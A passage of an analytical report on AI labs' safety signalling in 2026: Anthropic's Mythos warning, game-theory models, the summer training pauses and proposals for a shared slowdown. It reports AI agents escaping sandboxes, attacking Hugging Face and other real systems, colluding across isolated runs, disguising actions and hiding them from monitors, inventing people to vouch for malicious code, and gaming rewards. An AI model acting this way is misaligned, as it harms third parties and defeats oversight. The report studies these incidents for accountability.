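The table shows what changes if the gain from warning rises to 4 because of a subsidy, or if labs can also warn defenders through a confidential channel, for a gain of 1.8. A lab's cost of preparing a warning is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10.

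| | Advanced labs that warn | Less advanced labs that warn | Rival accelerates after a public warning | Rival's belief that a public warner is advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public warnings only** | 13% | 18% | 17% | 62.5% |
| **With a subsidy** | 26% | 37% | 35% | 62.5% |
| **With a confidential channel** | 18%, of which 4% in private | 19.5% | 5% | 62.5% |

The subsidy doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so acceleration becomes four times as common. Someone looking only at the published warnings would miss this, because the share of them that comes from advanced labs stays the same. The confidential channel increases warnings but makes acceleration rarer, because advanced labs can avoid alerting the rival. If a law made every lab publish its findings, the rival would accelerate after every report, because it would know that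 70% of reports came from advanced labs.

Ding's result about motives bears on Altman's charge. If a lab's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall accident risk. The lab would not go to the trouble of warning, and put up with a faster rival, unless it expected the protection to outweigh the added danger. Publicity removes this guarantee, because a lab that wins customers by warning may warn even when this makes an accident more likely. A modest reward can still help when labs would otherwise warn too seldom. Besides tempting labs to lie, advertising can therefore lead them to publish true warnings that do more harm than good.

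Ding's model fits the Mythos case imperfectly. In the model, a warning reveals only the danger, but Anthropic also published test scores, so OpenAI didn't have to guess how advanced Mythos was. Ding also notes that OpenAI had been running its restricted cyber programme since February, and that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

### Warnings that rivals suspect of exaggeration

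In Ding's model, the rival believes the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, models a case in which the rival may doubt it. Two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other, which may suspect that the evidence overstates the risk.

A lab that discloses selectively to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in everything it shares. Labs can also fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which each lab, afraid of losing its place in the race, requires so much evidence before acting that even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

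OpenAI was in that position in April 2026, with a model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview. But a rival that can build a model to check the danger can also create that danger, so the most credible warnings may come too late to stop it from spreading. An outside tester can check the claim earlier. The British tests did this for simulated attacks, but no outside tester did so for most of the flaws that Anthropic counted.

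The two models describe different failures, and a rival can show signs of both. Altman publicly dismissed Anthropic's warning as marketing while his company expanded its own cyber programme.

### The first Claude

Anthropic had held back a model once before, with much less publicity. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023.

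That October, CSET published its paper on costly signals in AI, which Helen Toner had co-written while on OpenAI's board. It treated the delay as a costly signal of restraint and contrasted it with the rush that ChatGPT had set off. Altman complained that the paper could damage OpenAI, which was under federal investigation. Toner defended it as academic analysis. The quarrel added to the tensions on the board, and weeks later she voted with the majority to dismiss him.

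Altman complained about the harm of a director criticising her own company, which doesn't show that Toner misread the delay. Better reasons to doubt her reading are that Anthropic was a young company that may not have been ready to serve millions of users, and that few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular. Anthropic probably gave up a great deal by waiting, but it could not have known how much.

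The 2022 delay was nevertheless better evidence of care than the 2026 Mythos announcement, which had a large audience from the first day. Anthropic got little publicity for the delay at the time, so marketing is a poor explanation for it. The lack of publicity also made the delay nearly useless as a message to rivals, who could hardly respond to restraint they didn't know about. CSET argues that labs should consider how and through which channels they reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it.

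### Telling concern from advertising

Anthropic may have been both sincerely worried and pleased by the attention. Altman was probably right that the announcement was good marketing, but that doesn't make it false. The evidence that Mythos Preview was dangerous is strong. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have acted the same way if the warning had brought it no benefit, because a lab that wanted only publicity could have made a similar announcement.

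Anthropic's spending is one test of its concern. In April, it offered up to 25 times as much in credits for its own model as it gave in cash to open-source groups. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and introduce customers to the product. By May, the company said the main obstacle had shifted from finding flaws to checking and patching them. Moving most of the money to the people who do that work would be good evidence of concern, because it would advertise the model much less.

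Anthropic could also publish its disappointing results as prominently as its successes. It reported how often reviewers lowered the model's severity ratings, but the public learned about the poor result on curl from curl's maintainers.

Anthropic's records from early 2026 could also help. The two-month delay was a real sacrifice if Anthropic had the chips ready and customers waiting, but it gave up little by withholding Mythos Preview if it lacked the chips to serve the model widely. Messages about the timing would show whether security staff or the sales department had pressed for a public launch.

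How Anthropic handles its next dangerous discovery may reveal more. A lab that mainly wants to protect people should be willing to warn defenders privately when they can fix the problem without a public announcement. This test has limits, because small software projects outside any private network also need the warning, and outsiders may not learn of a private warning for years. Halting a training run, as labs did that summer, is easier to distinguish from advertising, because the lab has no finished product to sell.

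## The training pauses of summer 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had paused some training after their models attacked real computer systems. These pauses are harder to dismiss as advertising than Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview. But both companies were also repairing failed test systems, which even a careless company would want to do.

### The attacks

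In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents began escaping to the internet on 8 July through a flaw in a shared software service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for help with the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

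OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents using the shared service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the escape.

Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own cyber test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real systems. The models could reach those systems because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online.

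On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar problem in a test where it had deliberately given models internet access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

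### What stopped and what continued

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might have "critical" cyber capability. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI disclosed its wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic followed on 31 August with *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

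The table lists what each company stopped. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and error from rewards. An RL environment is a task the model practises on.

| Company | What it stopped | When it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The cyber test and the research model mainly responsible for the attack | 20 to 25 July | No restart announced by 26 August |
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Immediately after the incident | Case by case |
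| OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Not disclosed | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | Much of it still paused on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Not disclosed | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Cyber tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents | By 31 August |
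| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | After the July incidents | Mostly after "several weeks"; some still paused on 31 August |

BNN Bloomberg's account of the October restart does not say whether it included the run that OpenAI had put on hold in August.

Much of the companies' work continued during the pauses. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI went on with smaller training runs and customer products. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Neither company reported stopping pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, on models meant for release. Anthropic did delay pretraining in November.

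OpenAI never gave a start date for its slowdown, as TechSpot pointed out, but its wording on 18 August implies that the two weeks were already over. If so, the slowdown began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra and before Senator Bernie Sanders's 10 August letter demanding action from the labs, which TechSpot suggested as a motive. The attack on Hugging Face and the staff petition of 28 July both came early enough to have prompted it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the attack is the most likely trigger for the two-week pause.

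Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that on 14 August Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Yet its pause of several weeks between the July incidents and 31 August very probably included that date. The statement is compatible with the pause, because Anthropic had paused some training environments rather than whole models, but anyone who relied on the statement would have thought that Anthropic had stopped nothing.

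### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. A complete two-week halt would use up about 15% of a lab's three-month lead over its rivals. OpenAI probably lost less than that, since it could use the idle chips for other work.

The monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, so it adds less than 20% to the company's total. If the monitored models used 30% of a lab's computing, monitoring would add about 6% to the total. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass this cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. This is an installment cost, paid over time, so it will be better evidence if OpenAI is still paying it in two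 years.

Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the attack. That is very little for a company reportedly preparing for a trillion-dollar share offering.

Anthropic made its largest disclosed sacrifice before the attacks. In April it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If the engineers were away for three months, Anthropic gave up nearly 40 engineer-years of product work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) lists this move among the company's responses to the incidents, but Anthropic's own post says that most teams had finished by early summer.

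The pauses did not obviously delay Anthropic's products. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its pause, although it may have finished training them earlier. OpenAI did delay GPT-6 Astra. According to AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026), people outside the company were using it by October, so if it was otherwise ready on 7 August, its release slipped by less than three months.

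Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons both to hurry and to stop, because either a delay or another attack on a stranger's computers could have put investors off. In November, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so its pause evidently did not deter many investors.

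### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the attack at its offices over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, agents had disguised some of their actions.

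The investigation could not confirm the pause, because OpenAI's repairs were outside its scope. OpenAI also chose the period the researchers studied and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that, in some decisions about wording, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

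OpenAI deserves some credit for openness. It twice invited the researchers back and gave them more data, and Platformer noted that the law did not require it to admit outsiders or publish so much detail. A company that wanted only to limit the embarrassment would have had little reason to let outsiders count the attackers.

In October, METR and Redwood reported that a separate review earlier in the year had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The finding mattered because monitoring was one of the main things OpenAI had promised in exchange for restarting.

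Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation of Anthropic's incidents. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are broad, but the investigation is about the incidents, not the halt. According to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave comparable American organisations access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, but not the UK institute. If the report is right, Anthropic left out the institute that had exposed the previous model's behaviour a few weeks earlier.

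Anthropic thought its models might have talked themselves into believing that real systems were simulated, and the institute's later work also helped to test this explanation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported in October that when the institute replayed its own scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Better labels on tests may therefore not be enough to prevent such attacks.

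Nobody outside the companies has publicly confirmed either halt. A cloud provider could see how many chips a lab was using, but a lab that pauses one run can move its chips to another run, so total use might hardly change. To confirm a pause, an inspector would need the lab's internal records of which runs started and stopped.

### Would a careless lab have stopped too?

Almost any company would have shut down the test and the research model that attacked Hugging Face, if only to avoid lawsuits, so those shutdowns are weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI's disclosure of the attack is weak evidence too, because Hugging Face had already announced a break-in and was investigating it.

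OpenAI's conduct from June to September is good evidence that it became more cautious. In June its staff saw agents misusing the shared service and let the test continue. In early July it restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of that service. In September, after a research model got limited internet access, it stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI said it had contained that incident, and BNN Bloomberg's account mentions no outside victim. The company's greater caution may have come partly from fear of a second scandal, which would have been much more damaging than the first.

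OpenAI had also paused before without a public scandal. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company cut off internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure, then restored limited access with more monitoring. But only OpenAI's own staff had been using the model, so the company probably lost little by pausing.

With Astra, OpenAI was keeping an existing promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reached the critical level. OpenAI kept this rule when it became expensive, whereas in February Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause. OpenAI could also have avoided the expense by rating Astra lower, because its own leaders make the final decision and outsiders had not tested the model. But the "critical" rating also signalled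 to investors and customers that Astra was very powerful. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so the rule may not survive in the same form.

The hold on the largest RL run could be the most informative step, because it had no end date and OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models would behave as intended before going ahead. Suppose 60% of careful labs and 20% of careless ones would hold back such a run. An observer who starts with a 30% belief that OpenAI is careful, and can confirm the hold, should raise it to about 56%. But outsiders have only the announcement. If a tenth of the careless labs that didn't hold back a run announced a hold anyway, and careful labs never did, the observer's belief should rise only to about 48%. If half of those careless labs did, both kinds of lab would be equally likely to announce a hold, and the observer should stay at 30%.

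An outright lie would have been risky because many employees would have known, and several senior safety staff had recently left the company. It would have been easier to mislead people with a true statement. Because the run was only planned, a lab still waiting for chips could have described an ordinary delay as a hold. OpenAI could address this doubt by showing an auditor its original schedule for the run.

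### Restraint or repair

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign and a possible guide for other labs. In her view, pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether or not it wants to, and does not require a fixed delay. Forlini reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The pause showed other labs that one of the leaders could stop some frontier training for two weeks and remain competitive.

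Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause also helped OpenAI keep researchers, and it would be evidence of what the staff wanted as much as of what the leadership wanted.

The evidence that the pauses were repair work comes mainly from the companies' own statements. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some environments so that it could install monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes a slowdown limited to certain high-risk work while OpenAI rebuilt its controls. Pausing to fix a safety problem is sensible, but it isn't a sign that a company wants to develop less AI. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), former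 OpenAI employee Steven Adler called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

The repair view fits most of the evidence. Most of the stops ended, or were due to end, when the companies had better sandboxes and monitors. The main exception is the hold on OpenAI's largest run, which better sandboxes alone would not end. OpenAI also had to learn more about how its models behave, and it could not know how long that would take or whether the results would be reassuring.

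Two of Anthropic's earlier decisions are better evidence of care than its summer pause, because no public accident forced them. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Both decisions were partly ordinary quality control, since a model that learns to cheat is also a worse product. Anthropic described them in its August post, when it needed to show that it had been careful, and no outsider has confirmed them.

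Anthropic's pause, like its delay of the first Claude, could not encourage a rival to hold back if the rival did not know about it. When OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, there was no public sign that Anthropic had stopped any training, and four days earlier Anthropic had said it did not need to. Both companies were probably holding back some training at the same time for part of that month, but neither could count on the other to keep doing so.

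## Calls by rival labs for a shared slowdown

In the autumn of 2026, after their companies had separately paused training, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic began saying publicly that they wanted to slow down together. They mostly asked other people to act. But by early December Anthropic was also doing some of what it had called for, and both companies had published figures that labs normally keep secret.

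### From June to December

In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. In July it endorsed the staff petition and wrote, in a statement reproduced by thezvi, that this research also pointed to the need for tools to pace AI development. Neither the research nor the endorsement committed Anthropic to any slowdown.

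On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI was doing more of the research, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

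He also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable argument, but it also suits Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 and had a much stronger position to protect by 2026.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that labs train on, disagreed. The four who agreed so quickly had probably not thought much about what they would lose by slowing down.

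On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for frontier labs and listed what Anthropic was already doing. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded to OpenAI's preferred way of measuring progress.

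The table sorts the main elements by how much each one binds the company that announced it.

| Element | Who and when | How far it binds the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing AI development | Anthropic, June and July | A wish, mainly for governments to act on |
| Common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments | Amodei, September | A wish that needs rivals and governments |
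| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve later ones | Amodei, 30 November | A wish for a law that would also bind Anthropic |
| Shared limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before passing each one | OpenAI, 30 November | A conditional offer without terms |
| Stopping if it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely | Amodei, 30 November | A unilateral promise that Anthropic alone would judge |
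| Never building superintelligence if that means surrendering human control | OpenAI, 30 November | A unilateral promise with no test for a breach |
| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic, 30 November | A unilateral promise, described as an experiment |
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, September | A unilateral promise, and an act since October |
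| A delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Anthropic, 30 November | An act under way until at least January |
| Publishing internal measurements of pretraining | OpenAI in November, Anthropic in December | An act already completed |

### Would a lab that meant to race say the same?

A call for everyone to slow down fails the self-signalling test, as the announcement in Aumann's example does, because a lab that has already decided to race still gains if its appeal succeeds. In Aumann's game it gains 1, or 3 if racing alone is worth 10 instead of 8. A lab that is less willing to cooperate can therefore gain more by persuading others to do so.

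The kind of slowdown a lab proposes could reveal more about its motives. A common ceiling on capability hurts the leader most, because followers can keep going until they reach it, so a lab that only wanted to catch up would ask for one. A lab that only wanted to protect its lead would ask instead for a common waiting period, which tends to preserve the existing order. OpenAI asked for ceilings. Amodei asked for a waiting period, but also for capability thresholds that would block models without matching safeguards, so his proposal doesn't neatly fit this self-interested pattern.

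Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". This disappointed people who wanted him to do more, but it may be his most credible sentence, because a lab that only wanted to look careful would have had reason to leave it out. Rivals can infer from it that Anthropic will probably not stop for long by itself, which the company's withdrawal of its pause promise in February also suggested.

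### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei called embedding evaluators in labs the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators would have lasting, employee-like access to a lab. They would check whether it followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

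About a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. The six-person team had company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

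METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early result of this arrangement. It examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

That is a legitimate concern, since a true warning can speed up a rival. But outsiders must still rely on METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. The agreement lets METR disclose that Anthropic has removed something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. They would not know this if Anthropic had written the report itself.

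In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had already answered no in September, arguing that METR had too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR itself had acknowledged connections that might require an accountant to turn down an audit: some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted some lab employees.

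Gyges is right that METR cannot act as a regulator, because it can't order Anthropic to do anything. But evaluators without authority can still make a promise more informative. If Anthropic expelled them, outsiders would probably notice, and the company would have to explain why. That gives Anthropic a reason not to back out, although a much weaker one than a law would. The evaluators' weak independence is harder to excuse, and using several organisations helps only if some of them have fewer ties to the company.

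### Fourteen days and six weeks

Amodei proposed a law requiring labs to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. A government agency could then lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", though safety and security researchers can use the model during that time.

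Anthropic will wait two weeks whatever its rivals do, but it will wait the other 46 to 76 days only if a law makes them wait too. If a lab normally spends two weeks testing a model before its researchers start using it, even the two-week wait changes little. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work, and the line between safety work and other research is often unclear.

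The pretraining delay runs from November until at least January. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve the alignment of its next model and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of care than the summer pauses, which followed attacks on real systems. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

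In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reached a very different figure. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how quickly AI could automate its own development. The table gives the group's median estimates, which are highly uncertain. The estimates for the two waiting periods assume that labs maintain those periods the whole time AI is taking over its own development.

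| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The model estimates that a six-week delay in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei's six weeks is the delay to one training run, while Lifland is measuring the delay to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the delayed run may produce a better AI model. A delay can therefore seriously hurt a company commercially while doing little to slow the technology.

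One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether this was just an ordinary gap between training runs. OpenAI's hold on its largest run had raised the same doubt. METR's team at Anthropic is well placed to answer the question by checking the original schedule.

Other changes may set Anthropic back more than the delay does. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff had moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are now moving, including some of the most senior leaders of capability work. Anthropic could move them back, but a company planning to race through the winter would be reluctant to give them up even temporarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause lasts until Anthropic improves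 its filters against misuse. It reduces sales, but does not by itself stop Anthropic from using better models internally to build the next ones, the danger the waiting period addresses.

### When slowing down alone makes sense

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, and no progress happened during each 14-day wait, he calculated that Anthropic's promise would delay that escape by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. In his view, a company that might destroy the world has a duty to delay doing so whether or not its rivals do the same.

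A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's position by comparing odds. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then look like a mistake, because a less careful developer would take the lead.

Extending the reader's example shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that slowing down raises the chance of a good outcome to 90% if Anthropic keeps its lead, and that there is a chance *x* that it loses the lead by slowing. Slowing alone is better only when

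0.9(1 − *x*) + 0.6*x* > 0.8,

which means that *x* must be below one third. But if Anthropic thought its rival was just as careful, the 0.6 would become 0.8, and slowing would be better unless Anthropic was certain to lose the lead. In this example, distrust of the rival is what makes restraint so risky. That gives labs a reason to let inspectors check one another's safeguards, since a lab that trusts its rival can afford to slow down more.

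Even a very short delay can be risky. If waiting two weeks raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to only 81%, a lab gains by waiting alone only if its chance of losing the lead is below about 5%.

Häggström is much more pessimistic about where the race leads, so he has less reason to value staying ahead. If the chance of a good outcome is only 10% with Anthropic ahead and 5% with a rival ahead, and slowing down could double the 10%, then slowing down unilaterally is worthwhile unless the chance of losing the lead is above two thirds. Amodei seems to accept this logic, since he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and Häggström disagree mainly about how likely a good outcome is.

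These calculations leave out profit. A lab that also values the profits of leading will slow down only if the chance of losing its place is smaller, even if it shares Häggström's fears. Lifland objects to Amodei's plan because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so a plan confined to American labs can't be enough. Still, he welcomed the 14-day wait, partly because it gives a lab practice in waiting.

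### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI proposed two principles: labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can be relative to people, and they should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that shared rules were necessary to keep cautious labs from falling behind, and cited OpenAI's September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost".

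Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. OpenAI wrote only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it set no date for agreeing on any of this. Anthropic could not have accepted the offer because it contained no specific terms.

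OpenAI could have made a more informative offer without risking much. For example, it could have named a limit for its next model and promised to respect it for three months if Anthropic and Google did the same. A lab that meant to race would have hesitated to make that offer, since its rivals might have accepted.

### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI favours perplexity as the measure of progress towards these limits, calling it its "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had made the proposal the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gives the correct token a probability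 of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

Researchers often use an equivalent figure called loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In this example the loss is 2 bits per token, since 2² = 4.

Perplexity is more concrete than a promise to be careful, and it doesn't become useless when models start getting every question right, as many tests do. It also has an advantage over limits on computing power, because a lab with a more efficient training method can build a better model without more chips.

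One practical problem with using perplexity is that labs divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500 bits. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second about 5.7. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing labs (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

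Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that gives the letter Z zero probability would have infinite perplexity but still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once, but a lab could do something subtler. If the model with a perplexity of 4 learned to give one correct token in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its perplexity would rise to about 4.5. It would look weaker but lose almost no practical value. A limit on perplexity would bring back the two-audience problem, since labs would want to look weak to inspectors and strong to customers.

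The most serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but noted that later reinforcement learning does not affect it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

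Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would probably have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 but few of OpenAI's other models before GPT-5.3, so most of the company's progress in those years would have been legal.

Lorica reports that Anthropic is concerned a limit would lead labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and to use the wait to find better ways to train. Labs could then jump ahead as soon as the limit loosened. Larsen and his colleagues also worry about this jump, but they still support the proposal because a delay is useful even if some catching up follows, and because labs could add other limits later.

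Anthropic prefers a wider set of measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. These measures relate more directly to the danger that both companies describe. But they would be harder for an outsider to check than a score on a fixed piece of text, because a lab has to decide what counts as research done by AI.

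The exchange of figures may turn out to matter more than the choice of measure. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's data gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own data, and four days later Kaplan did so, writing that he was responding in kind. OpenAI had given up some competitive advantage, and its main rival had done the same within weeks. Both probably gave up little, since a steeply improving curve also impresses investors and recruits. But each lab now knows that the other will reciprocate at least a small concession.

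### Speaking to investors

Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares, and its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay. US law generally makes a company liable for important false statements in the documents it uses to sell shares for the first time, even if nobody meant to deceive. For other public statements, investors usually have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

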